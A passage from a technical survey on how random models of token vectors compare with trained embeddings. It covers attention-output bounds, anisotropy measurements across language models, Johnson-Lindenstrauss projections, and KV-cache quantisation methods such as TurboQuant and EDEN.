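The proof expands each softmax weight around the uniform weight 1/n. Except for a token's score against itself, all scores are at most of order √(ln n/d), by the same union bound that limits coherence. Each of the other weights therefore equals 1/n, plus the score divided by n, plus a correction of relative size (ln n)/d. The uniform part gives the average of n random tokens, whose length is of order 1/√n, or √(ln n/n) if the bound must hold for all n outputs at once. The part proportional to the score moves the output towards the query by about 1/d. The correction adds at most a multiple of (ln n)/d, even if all its terms point in the same direction.

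At n = 8,192 and d = 768, the two terms in the bound are 0.033 and 0.012, and the actual length is about 0.011. The second term contains a logarithm because the method treats every key as if it had the largest score. When Q, K and V are the identity, the length tends to about 1/d as n goes to infinity.

Two details of the written proof need correcting. The appendix states the bound as C(ln n)/d, omitting the first term. This version fails when n ln n is close to d, because the norm of the plain average of the tokens is then much larger than (ln n)/d. At d = 768, the norm remains larger until n reaches about 7,400. The appendix also bounds the correction for a token's weight on itself only by 2, which is too weak for the conclusion. The correction is of order 1/n, which the condition on n makes no larger than (ln n)/d, so the theorem in the main text still holds.

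The result matters in practice when choosing where to place normalisation. In Post-LN, the model adds the attention output to the token and then rescales the sum, so a short output barely turns the token. Peri-LN and nGPT normalise the attention output before adding it, so its small length no longer slows the turning. In the first layer of the example, tokens then turn about 90 times as fast, if they start at length 1 and nGPT's learned step size is 1. Karagodin and colleagues leave out feed-forward layers and do not train a model, so their analysis does not show whether the faster start improves a trained model.

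### Random keys as the hardest case for memory

Random tokens can also show that a worst-case bound cannot be improved. In the memory problem of Chen and colleagues, queries and keys have length at most r, and the softmax denominator may have a relative error of ε. An earlier algorithm needs memory proportional to exp(2r²)/ε. One factor of exp(r²) comes from the largest possible term, which sets the scale of the error. The other comes from the smallest possible denominator, n exp(−r²), which occurs when all the keys point away from the query.

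Random keys are very unlikely to come near this second extreme. About half of them have a positive inner product with the query, and each of those adds at least 1 to the denominator, so the denominator is at least n/4 with high probability. This removes a factor of exp(r²) from the memory. For vectors with 64 coordinates and length 8, with inner products divided by √64 as usual, r² = 8, and the exponential factor in the memory falls from 8.9 million to about 3,000.

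Chen and colleagues obtain nearly the same saving for every input, however the tokens arose. Their algorithm looks for dense groups of keys, in which a noticeable share of the data has a large inner product with a single direction. It separates each group, moves the origin to the group's centre and rescales. For a group in a ball of radius r′, the exponent falls from 2r² to 2rr′, which is at most r² when r′ is at most r/2. The remaining keys contain no dense groups and behave enough like random keys for the larger denominator to apply. The total memory is exp(r²)/ε, up to smaller corrections in the exponent.

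The proof that no algorithm can do much better uses the encoding described earlier, in which one party stores Gaussian keys and the other tests whether a given key is among them. Near-orthogonality alone does not make this test reliable. Suppose the keys have 64 coordinates and a typical squared length of 8. The matching key contributes exp(8), or 2,981, to the sum. A million other keys contribute about 1.65 million in total, with a standard deviation of about 2,160, so the matching key's contribution is only 1.4 standard deviations.

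The remedy is to send extra information about the stored keys, in this example the sums of all products of up to two coordinates. The second party can use these 2,145 numbers to compute and subtract the smooth part of the noise. With Hermite polynomials, the fluctuation drops to about 770 while the signal only falls to about 2,910, so the ratio rises from 1.4 to 3.8. Subtracting the first three terms of the ordinary Taylor series instead would leave a fluctuation of about 1,110. Since the extra numbers take up little space, the program's memory must hold nearly all the remaining information about which of the keys are present.

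For small r, if d is (ln n)^a for some constant a > 1, the memory required by the same combination grows as (1/ε)^(1 − 1/a), apart from lower-order factors. Chen and colleagues prove this is the best possible for a > 2. At d = (ln n)², the upper bound is about 1/√ε, so making the answer a hundred times more accurate takes about ten times the memory.

### Reading such a bound

The appropriate kind of bound depends on who chooses the tokens. A limit on what any prompt can achieve has to cover deliberately aligned tokens. If it assumed random cosines instead, it would no longer cover those prompts. Ordinary text is not chosen adversarially, so a worst-case constant of 10¹² is of little use for predicting how attention behaves on it, and a measured quantity such as H is a better guide.

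The scale of the token lengths can reverse a theorem's conclusion. Karagodin and colleagues use unit tokens with β = 1, so no score exceeds 1. At the usual β = √d, if the product of Q and K is the identity and d = 768, a token's exponentiated score with itself is 1.1 × 10¹², while its exponentiated scores with 8,191 other tokens total about 13,500. Each token therefore attends almost only to itself, and the first output has a length near 1 instead of 0.011. Before applying such a theorem, it helps to work out the largest and typical scores under its conventions, as in the first table of this section.

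The easiest assumption to overlook is that the tokens and weights are independent. Random tokens have small scores under any matrices fixed in advance, but training fits the matrices to the tokens. For example, with 100 random query tokens and 100 random key tokens at d = 768, a single rotation chosen after the tokens are drawn can align every query with its assigned key at an average cosine of about 0.97. The 100 matched scores are then close to the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, even though the tokens were drawn at random and the rotation preserves their lengths.

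Selecting tokens by score also breaks their independence, even with untrained matrices. Mudarisov and colleagues treat the weights as constants, but the softmax computes them from the tokens, and the selected tokens are those with the highest scores. If Q and K are the identity and d = 64, the top 16 of 1,024 random tokens share a component along the query, so their average cosine with one another is about 0.1 instead of 0. For 15 such tokens with equal weights, the cross terms from the 210 ordered pairs more than double the squared length of the sum.

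## How far trained embeddings depart from the random models

Trained token vectors differ from both random models in five main ways. They share a mean direction, vary more in some directions than in others, and form clusters of related tokens. Their lengths also vary more than in the random models, and a few coordinates can be much larger than the rest. Researchers call any uneven spread of directions anisotropy, but different kinds of anisotropy affect the cosines between vectors differently.

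### A shared direction shifts every cosine

As in the attention section, suppose every token has the same component along a shared direction, and this component accounts for a fraction ρ of the token's squared length. The cosine of two tokens is then ρ + (1 − ρ)u, where u is the cosine of their parts perpendicular to that direction. If those parts are random, the center of the bell curve of cosines moves from 0 to ρ, and its width is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The curve is wider if the size of the shared component varies between tokens.

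In a large collection, the mean cosine nearly equals the squared length of the average unit vector. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the length of the average vector divided by the average length. If all token vectors have the same length, squaring this ratio gives the mean cosine, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.25.

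Luisto computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in 13 older models. The mean ranged from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In the smallest GPT-2, it was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.054. A cosine of 0 is five standard deviations below that mean, so almost no pairs of its tokens are orthogonal. If all the normalized embeddings share the same component, the cosines between their remaining, perpendicular parts have a standard deviation of 0.054/0.73, or 0.074, which matches isotropic vectors in about 185 dimensions.

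Once shifted and rescaled, the distributions for the different models looked much like one another and like a normal curve. Luisto was unsure whether this was surprising. We would expect it from the central limit theorem if the perpendicular parts vary in many directions.

### Unequal variances and the effective dimension

Now suppose the mean is zero but the variances differ. Any Gaussian token with covariance matrix Σ can be rotated so that its coordinates are independent, with variances λ₁, λ₂, … equal to the eigenvalues of Σ. For two such tokens, the product xᵢyᵢ has mean 0 and variance λᵢ². The inner product therefore has variance λ₁² + λ₂² + …, which is tr(Σ²), where tr (the trace) is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The mean squared length of each token is tr Σ. If the lengths stay close to their typical value, the variance of the cosine is about tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)². Isotropic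 tokens in D dimensions have variance 1/D, so the two agree when D equals

(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

This is the effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio. It equals d when all variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (2023) likewise finds that, for centred data, equal eigenvalues minimise the variance of the cosine.

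Suppose the variances of 768 coordinates are λᵢ = 1/i. They add up to 7.22 and their squares to 1.644, so the effective dimension is 7.22²/1.644, or about 32. The spread of the cosine is then near 1/√32, or 0.18, compared with 0.036 if all the variances were equal. Every coordinate still varies, but the first ten account for 41 percent of the total variance.

The exact spread for Gaussian tokens with these variances is about 0.16, which corresponds to 39 isotropic dimensions. The approximation is too high because it treats lengths as fixed. The squared length has a standard deviation of 25 percent of its mean, and tokens in pairs with large inner products tend to be unusually long. Scaling every token to length 1 and replacing Σ with the matrix of average products of the scaled tokens' coordinates makes the formula exact for the mean squared cosine.

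Even an exact effective dimension describes only the spread of the inner product. The excess kurtosis of the Gaussian inner product is 6 tr(Σ⁴)/(tr(Σ²))², which is 2.4 in this example and 0.19 for 32 equal variances, so extreme inner products are much more common here than with equal variances. Dominant coordinates make the effective dimension more misleading. In the earlier example with one dominant coordinate out of 768, the effective dimension is 70, but the inner product is distributed almost like the product of a single pair of coordinates.

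### Clusters and lengths

Clusters of related tokens hardly affect the spread of cosines. Suppose each of 130,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of 0.5 with ten related tokens and is otherwise random. The related tokens add 0.25 × 10/130,000 to the mean squared cosine, which widens the spread by only 4 percent. But each token's nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 if all the tokens were random.

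*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) compares samples of 2,000 words from 300-dimensional GloVe and Word2Vec word embeddings with Gaussian samples of the same mean and covariance, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The local dimension, estimated from the distances between each point and its 20 nearest neighbours, was 26 to 27 for the words and 61 to 71 for the Gaussian samples. The words therefore have local structure that their covariance does not explain. The estimate can be misleading on its own, because it is far below 300 even for the Gaussian samples, which fill all 300 dimensions.

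Quigley then trained embeddings on Wikipedia text and on shuffled copies of it, which keep the frequency of each word but destroy its context. The embeddings trained on shuffled text retained at most 13 percent of the gap in local dimension. Most of the local structure therefore comes from which words occur together.

Trained tokens also vary more in length than Gaussian ones, which affects their inner products but not their cosines. The standard deviation of length is 11 percent of the mean in GPT-2's input table, by Luisto's figures, and 30 percent in Quigley's Word2Vec sample, compared with 2.6 percent for Gaussian tokens at d = 768. In the Word2Vec sample, the rankings of pairs by distance and by cosine were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.09).

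### Input embeddings in recent models

*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the input embeddings of eight recent models. For each model, it compared 4,096 randomly chosen tokens with every other token in the vocabulary, excluding special tokens. It scaled the vectors to length 1 but did not subtract the mean. The table shows five of the models and, for comparison, 130,000 random tokens with 4,096 coordinates, the dimension of the Llama, Qwen3 and Nemotron models.

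| Model | Mean cosine | Spread | Pairs beyond ±0.1 | Nearest neighbour (median) | Tokens above 0.3, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.12% | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.09% | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.86% | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.042 | 5.2% | 0.42 | 5.0 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.030 | 1.2% | 0.48 | 12.3 |
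| Random tokens | 0 | 0.016 | 1 in 7 billion | 0.07 | 0 |

Most pairs are close to what the random models predict. The spread for Llama is only 25 percent wider than for random tokens, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 2,600. In all eight models, more than 94 percent of pairs have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, but this is weaker agreement than it may seem, because practically every random pair would fall in that range.

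The random models fail to predict how similar tokens are to their nearest neighbours. For Nemotron, isotropic tokens would have a median nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.07. A normal curve with the measured mean and spread raises this to 0.14, but the actual value is 0.34. The mean and spread therefore cannot explain the close neighbours, which come from clusters of related tokens.

For some purposes these neighbours hardly matter. Jia and colleagues added random noise to Nemotron's token vectors and checked whether each noisy vector was still closest in angle to its original token. If all tokens were orthogonal, half of the noisy vectors would be closer to another token once the noise was 14.4 times as long as the token. The measured ratio was 14.2. At that noise level, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.34 has about a 0.5 percent chance of being closer than the original, compared with 0.07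 percent for an orthogonal token. But each token has only a few such neighbours, and about 130,000 other tokens are nearly orthogonal to it. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the shared direction. Jia and colleagues show that a shared direction lowers the ratio by a factor of √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the mean cosine. Nemotron's mean cosine of 0.027 lowers it from 14.4 to 14.2.

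### Models that use one table for input and output

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) covers more models but reports only one number for each, ε, which is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. Of 45 open models, 31 have ε below 0.1 and the other 14 have ε above 0.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, ε is 0.055, the same as the value from Jia and colleagues' measurements.

The models with high ε typically have mean cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, so the main cause of the high ε is a direction shared across tokens. Nearly all of these models have tied embeddings, where one table supplies both the input and output vectors. In the untied models that Guha examined, the input and output vectors of the same token are largely orthogonal, so a tied table is a compromise between two different arrangements.

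One explanation in the literature, which *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) repeats, is that training pushes the output vectors of rare tokens in a common direction. Training lowers the score of every token that does not come next, which pushes that token's output vector away from the current hidden state. Rare tokens receive few other updates, so these pushes dominate. In a tied model, the input vectors move too. But tying cannot be the whole cause, because some tied Gemma models have low ε and some untied models have high ε.

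Among the models with low ε, ε tends to fall as d increases. Guha suggests that larger models may tend towards tighter orthogonality, but leaves other explanations open. However, ε also falls with d for random vectors, where it equals 2/√d. Relative to this baseline, the larger models are often less orthogonal. The measured ε is 1.4 times the random value in Phi 2 (d = 2,560), 1.8 times in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.1 times in Llama 3.1 405B (d = 16,384).

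Training has made Llama 2 7B's token embeddings less orthogonal than chance. Its 32,000 tokens have ε = 0.0645, while the same number of random vectors at d = 4,096 would have ε = 0.031 by the same measure. Guha argues that training packs tokens far more efficiently than chance, because a formula fitted to random vectors allows only 277 at Llama's ε. But that formula limits the largest cosine in a collection, while a few percent of trained pairs usually exceed ε. Guha's estimate that the model has room for 40 million directions also mistakenly treats ε as a limit on overlap.

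### Hidden states are a different case

After the first layer, a token's vector depends on its context, and the cosines between vectors can be much larger. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through 21 base models and computed the cosines of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer. They report a mean cosine of 0.99 for the base version of Qwen3-8B. The mean for the input embeddings of Qwen3-8B is 0.017.

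Their results also show why one measure of anisotropy is not enough. OPT-6.7B has the same mean cosine of 0.99, but it takes 3,477 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by variance) to account for 98 percent of the variance around the mean. In Qwen3-8B, two components are enough at the layer where the languages share most, and the effective dimension there is at most about 2.1, even after subtracting the mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports mean cosines together with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is distributed.

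A model whose embeddings have a low effective dimension may still use the other directions. When Holmström and colleagues removed the two largest components, the remainder was much more isotropic and contained most of the information about which language a sentence was in.

The vector that a single layer adds to the running total is closer to the random model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that these vectors in a Llama model lie mostly in 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between vectors from adjacent layers and different tokens had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the isotropic value. The study treats a cosine below −0.1 as a sign that one layer partly cancels the previous one. Isotropic vectors would produce such a cosine about once in 14 billion comparisons, but a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard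 deviation would produce one about once in 600. For this reason, the study measured the baseline instead of assuming isotropic vectors.

Text-embedding models also produce a strong common direction in their final layer. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) fed each vocabulary token to these models as a separate sentence. The mean cosine between tokens was 0.57 in bge-large-en-v1.5 and 0.81 in instructor-large, with standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.023. With a threshold of three standard deviations from zero, nearly every pair of tokens would count as related.

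### Is anisotropy a defect?

Early work treated anisotropy as a problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Mu and Viswanath found that word vectors share a mean direction and a few leading components, which reflect word frequency more than meaning. Removing them improved performance on several tasks. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar problem in text generators and proposed a penalty to reduce it. The same year, Ethayarajh found anisotropy throughout the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

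Holmström and colleagues summarise later studies that qualified this view. Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the apparent anisotropy comes from a shift shared by all the vectors, which are closer to isotropic after the mean is subtracted. Other studies found that anisotropy does little harm to clustering, that perfect isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and that making a model less isotropic during fine-tuning can improve it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure isotropy.

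Das and Chaudhari's experiments on image encoders mainly count against one part of the Gaussian model, the independence of length and direction, although they claim in the title that features should not be isotropic. The LeJEPA objective they examine pulls together the vectors of different crops of the same image. The penalty for a mismatch between crops grows with the square of the vectors' length, so training gives ambiguous images shorter vectors. Forcing length and direction to be independent works against this.

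On ImageNet-100, the original LeJEPA penalty gave an accuracy of 78.9 percent. A penalty that more effectively enforced uniform directions, Gaussian lengths and independence gave 80.0 percent, and dropping the independence requirement raised this to 81.0 percent. On another dataset, the version without this requirement also had a higher effective dimension, 49 to 53 out of 64, compared with 40 for the original at the end of training. More uniform directions thus accompanied better results. In a later version of the method, vector length helped predict whether an image would be classified correctly. A classifier was right on 76.7 percent of all ImageNet-1k validation images, but on 91.8 percent of the tenth with the longest vectors.

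These experiments support nearly uniform directions for image features when the later task is unknown, but they do not show that token vectors should also have uniform directions. A language model learns its token vectors for a known task, predicting text, and the vectors for "cat" and "cats" should probably be close together.

### Which conclusions survive

If tokens are independent and have mean zero, a lower effective dimension changes the numbers in the results about typical pairs but not their form. With variances of 1/i at d = 768, subtracting one token's component along another still leaves 97.5 percent of the first token's squared length on average. Storage is affected more, since the rule that allowed about 9 of 50,000 tokens in a plain sum at d = 768 would not allow even one at an effective dimension of 39. The effective dimension also depends on which result it is used for. For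 these variances, the quantity that replaces d in the triangle test for geometry is about 3.

A shared direction invalidates some results but barely affects others. Suppose a model stores 20 GPT-2 tokens, each scaled to length 1, by adding them together. With a mean cosine of 0.27, the average inner product with the sum is 5.4 for an absent token and 6.1 for a stored one. A threshold of one half would accept almost every token, stored or not, but ranking the candidates can still work because the shared direction adds about the same amount to each inner product.

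The same cancellation occurs in softmax attention, because a component shared by every key only adds a constant to the scores in a row. But the output does change, because the average of n unit tokens has a length near √ρ for large n, instead of 1/√n. For GPT-2's table, √ρ is 0.52. The bound of Karagodin and colleagues on the first attention output therefore does not apply to such tokens.

The formulas for coherence and nearest neighbours assume that close pairs occur independently, so they fail when tokens cluster. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.8 with "cat", their cosine with each other must be at least 0.28. No choice of effective dimension can reproduce this dependence. Real passages add more because they repeat words, and two copies of the same token have a cosine of 1 in any input table. Training also aligns queries with relevant keys, so their scores can be far larger than either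 random model predicts.

These departures do not affect the comparison of a trained vector with a fresh random direction. That comparison requires only one of the two vectors to be random, and it still depends on the full dimension d.

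## Random rotations that make projections predictable for any tokens

Only one of the two vectors has to be random, so engineers can multiply every token by the same random d × d rotation matrix Π. For any fixed token x, Πx is uniform on the sphere of radius ‖x‖, so each coordinate of Πx, divided by ‖x‖, has the same distribution as the cosine between two random tokens. For example, at d = 768, the rotated coordinates of a one-hot token have a typical size of 0.036, and the largest is around 0.12.

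The rotation Π preserves inner products, ⟨Πx, Πy⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩, so two tokens with a cosine of 0.8 still have a cosine of 0.8 afterward, and a direction shared by all the tokens remains shared. The rotation makes the size of each coordinate predictable, and therefore also the error from dropping or rounding coordinates.

### Dropping coordinates

Keeping k of the d rotated coordinates projects x onto a random k-dimensional subspace. The share of its squared length that is kept follows the Beta distribution given earlier, with mean k/d. Multiplying the kept coordinates by √(d/k) makes their squared length equal that of x on average, with a relative standard deviation of at most √(2/k), or 5.1 percent at k = 768. The same holds for x − y, and so for the squared distance between two tokens.

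The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all pairs among n tokens. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the projection changes every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

k ≥ ln(n²/δ) / (ε²/4 − ε³/6).

The proof starts by bounding the tails of the Beta distribution, which shows that a single squared distance falls outside the tolerance with probability at most 2 exp(−k(ε²/4 − ε³/6)). A union bound over all pairs then bounds the probability that any of the distances falls outside it.

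For 50,000 tokens, a tolerance of 10 percent and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 11,200 dimensions, more than the original embeddings have in the smallest GPT-2 or the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. At k = 768, it guarantees only that the error is at most 44 percent, although the typical error is about 5 percent. The original dimension does not appear in the formula, so the lemma is most useful for vectors with hundreds of thousands of coordinates or more.

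*Node Similarities Under Random Projections* (Tadić, Becker and Neville, 2025) quotes a version without the cubic term, which gives 10,500 here. This version is adequate for small ε but too optimistic for ε near 1.

### Inner products and cosines after a projection

Tadić, Becker and Neville study how well inner products and cosines are preserved when vectors are multiplied by a matrix with k rows of independent normal entries, each with variance 1/k. Each row maps x and y to a pair of normal numbers whose correlation is c, the cosine of x and y, so the errors follow the formulas for correlated Gaussian tokens. For large k, the projected inner product has standard deviation ‖x‖‖y‖√((1 + c²)/k), and the projected cosine has standard deviation (1 − c²)/√k. The table gives both at k = 768.

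| True cosine | Error of the inner product, as a share of ‖x‖‖y‖ | Error of the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0 |

The cosine is more accurate for similar vectors, but not for nearly orthogonal ones.

Tadić and colleagues apply this to large networks, where each node's vector lists its links, divided by their number. In their example, a node with ten million links and a node with ten share one neighbour. The true inner product is 10⁻⁸, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error 100 times that size. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, although they call it severely biased. Using the cosine would not help with this pair, because their cosine is 10⁻⁴ and a tolerance of 0.01 is again 100 times as large.

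Cosines help when a search compares vectors of different lengths. The error in an inner product grows with the vectors' lengths, so a long, unrelated vector can outrank a short, related one by chance. Tadić and colleagues also give the exact probability that a projection reverses the order of two inner products. If a query has cosines of 0.50 and 0.45 with two orthogonal unit vectors, a projection to 768 dimensions reverses their order 16 percent of the time.

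### TurboQuant: rounding the coordinates

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache usually uses 16 bits per coordinate, and for long texts it takes up much of the available memory. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) compresses the cache to a few bits per coordinate without looking at the data in advance.

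The method stores the length of a vector separately, scales the vector to length 1 and rotates it. It then replaces each coordinate with the nearest of 2^b fixed levels, where b is the number of bits per coordinate. The distribution of the coordinates is known, so the Lloyd-Max algorithm can choose the levels beforehand to minimise the mean squared error. For large d and b = 2, the levels are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d. At d = 128 these are ±0.040 and ±0.133, so a coordinate of 0.10 becomes 0.133. To decode, the method looks up the levels and reverses the rotation.

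Without the rotation, the same levels would turn the 1 of a one-hot token into 0.133 and its zeros into ±0.040, for a squared error of 0.95. With the rotation, the expected squared error is 0.117 for every unit vector. This expectation is the sum of d equal terms, so calculating it doesn't require the coordinates to be independent.

Zandieh and colleagues bound the squared error D by 2.72/4^b and prove that no method can guarantee less than 1/4^b for every input. But averaged over rotations, the decoded vector is (1 − D)x, so inner products with it are too small on average. At one bit, they average 2/π, or 64 percent, of their true values.

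To remove this bias, they use only b − 1 bits for the levels and the last bit for the residual r, the difference between x and its decoded version. A method called QJL multiplies r by a matrix of independent standard normal numbers and stores only the signs of the result and ‖r‖. For one row s of that matrix and a query y, the product of ⟨s, y⟩ and the sign of ⟨s, r⟩ has mean √(2/π)⟨y, r⟩/‖r‖. Multiplying by √(π/2)‖r‖ and averaging over the rows gives an unbiased estimate of ⟨y, r⟩. Adding this estimate to the inner product of y with the decoded vector gives an unbiased estimate of ⟨y, x⟩.

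### A single scale factor does better

In *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) point out that TurboQuant's first stage is a special case of EDEN, a method that several of them published in 2022. EDEN also rotates and rounds, but then multiplies the decoded vector by a stored number. One choice of this number minimises the squared error, and another makes inner-product estimates unbiased without a residual step. The table gives large-d values for unit vectors. Its last two columns show d times the mean squared error of an inner product with a nearly orthogonal query.

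| Bits | Squared error, TurboQuant's first stage | Lower limit for any method | Inner product, TurboQuant with residual step | Inner product, unbiased EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 | 0.054 | 0.0096 |

Zandieh and colleagues give 0.047 instead of 0.054 at 4 bits because they round the 3-bit squared error down to 0.03. Their often-quoted factor of 2.7 from the optimum applies only to the squared error. For inner products, their bounds differ by a factor of 17.

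EDEN with 2 bits is more accurate than TurboQuant's unbiased version with 3 bits. Part of the reason is that the rows of a rotation are exactly orthogonal, while the rows of QJL's matrix of normal entries are only nearly orthogonal. Their small overlaps add exactly 1 to the one-bit error, raising it from 0.57 to 1.57. Ben-Basat and colleagues also repeated TurboQuant's accuracy experiments with its published code and found EDEN better in every setting they tried. EDEN is their own method, but the error calculation supports their result.

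In attention, the residual step can add noise that does more harm than the bias it removes. If all keys are quantized to 3 bits, the bias multiplies every score by about 0.965, which acts like a slightly smaller β. The residual step removes that bias but raises the typical error of an unrelated key's score from 0.18 to 0.43, assuming queries and keys of length √d and the usual division by √d. *OScaR* (2026) omits the step from its TurboQuant baseline because the step lowered model performance in tests.

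### Results on caches and vector search

Zandieh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts. The average score was 50.06 with the full cache, 50.06 with 3.5 bits per coordinate and 49.44 with 2.5. In a separate test, the model found a sentence hidden in up to 104,000 tokens as reliably with a quarter of the cache memory as with all of it. These runs used some information about the data, since they gave more bits to coordinates with unusually large values. The split described for 2.5 bits, with 32 coordinates at 3 bits and 96 at 2, averages 2.25 bits before counting the stored lengths.

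Larger models and harder tasks gave worse results. Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested four models with 30 billion to over 200 billion parameters in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. The 4-bit version lost 1 to 4 points on most benchmarks, while versions with 3-bit keys lost up to 20 points on difficult mathematics and coding. On retrieval from texts of up to 256,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 45.8 without compression, 42.3 with 4 bits and 31.2 with 3 bits.

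Compression also reduced throughput to 66–80 percent of the uncompressed rate, because the software has to decode the cache before computing attention. Under heavy load, however, the smaller cache cut the wait for Llama-3.3-70B's first token from about 17 seconds to under 3.5. Kurtić and colleagues recommend defaulting to FP8, an 8-bit number format that doubles cache capacity without slowing the model.

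For vector search, Zandieh and colleagues report better recall than both product quantisation, which learns its levels from the data, and RaBitQ, an earlier random-rotation method. They also report that encoding 100,000 vectors with 1,536 coordinates took 0.0013 seconds, compared with 2,268 seconds for RaBitQ. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Gao, the first author of RaBitQ, disputes the timing comparison. He writes that the TurboQuant team ran its own Python translation of RaBitQ on one processor core but ran TurboQuant on an A100 graphics processor. He quotes an email from TurboQuant's second author that confirms the single core. The timings are therefore a poor measure of the methods' relative speed.

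Gao also objects that the paper does not mention RaBitQ's rotation and that it calls RaBitQ's guarantees suboptimal, although he and his colleagues had proved them asymptotically optimal. Gao says TurboQuant's first author promised to correct the claim about the guarantees and the timings after the ICLR 2026 conference, but declined to discuss the similarity because random rotation is a standard technique.

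Learning from the data can still improve accuracy, especially in low dimensions. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), product quantisation at the lowest bit rate was more accurate than RaBitQ by 29.5 points at d = 128 and by 1.9 at d = 768, but less accurate by 2.3 at d = 1,024. Each dimension came from a different dataset, so dimension alone may not explain the trend.

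### One rotation for all tokens

The guarantees average over rotations, but a cache uses the same rotation for every token, as *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) notes. If the keys share a direction, the rotation turns it into a fixed offset in each coordinate, so the values there no longer centre on zero. *UltraQuant* (2026) refitted the 4-bit levels to real keys and reduced the squared error by 10.3 percent. The rotation still mattered more, because without it even tuned levels gave about 2.3 times the error.

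If a common offset accounts for half of every key's squared length, subtracting it before rounding halves the squared error, the same reduction as adding about half a bit per coordinate. *SealKV* (Balın, 2026) does this for blocks of neighbouring tokens and codes the coordinates of each block together. At 2 bits, the cache is 6.6 times smaller and Qwen3-14B loses as little as 0.37 points. SealKV also computes attention directly from the compressed codes, and at 4 bits its peak decoding throughput with 64,000 tokens of context is 2.81 times the uncompressed rate. Adding offset subtraction to three existing methods raised their retrieval scores on GPT-OSS-120B by up to 32 points.

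### What a fast rotation loses

Multiplying a vector by a fully random rotation takes about d² operations. Most software therefore uses a randomised Hadamard transform, which flips the sign of each coordinate at random and then mixes the coordinates with a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions. This takes about d log₂ d operations, or 896 instead of 16,384 at d = 128. Like a fully random rotation, it preserves all inner products exactly, but its only randomness is in the d signs.

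As with random-sign tokens, each new coordinate is close to normal only if the vector's length is spread over many coordinates. In *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms*, Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) give the example (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, …, 0), whose transformed coordinates are all 0 or ±√(2/d). One-bit rounding with the best scale then has a squared error of 0.5, instead of 0.36 for normal coordinates.

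A second transform with fresh signs provably repairs this. The first transform spreads the vector's length across its coordinates, and the Berry-Esseen bound then applies to the second. For any input, the cumulative distribution of each rescaled coordinate is within 1.28/√d of the normal one. The bound is 0.02 at d = 4,096 but 0.11 at d = 128, a common size for cached keys, so the guarantee is weak for caches. Methods that round several coordinates together need a third transform, because two can leave the coordinates too dependent on each other. One transform is enough for inputs that are already well spread out, which software can check with little computation from the sum of the absolute cubes of the coordinates and the largest coordinate.

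*DASHQuant* (Feng, Indyk and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single transform and instead shifts the rounding levels by a random amount. It is unbiased for every input, and its squared error approaches TurboQuant's bound of 2.72/4^b as the number of bits b grows. Because this result holds only in the limit, it gives no specific guarantee at the 2 to 4 bits that caches use. The version for inner products also needs almost 4 extra bits per coordinate.
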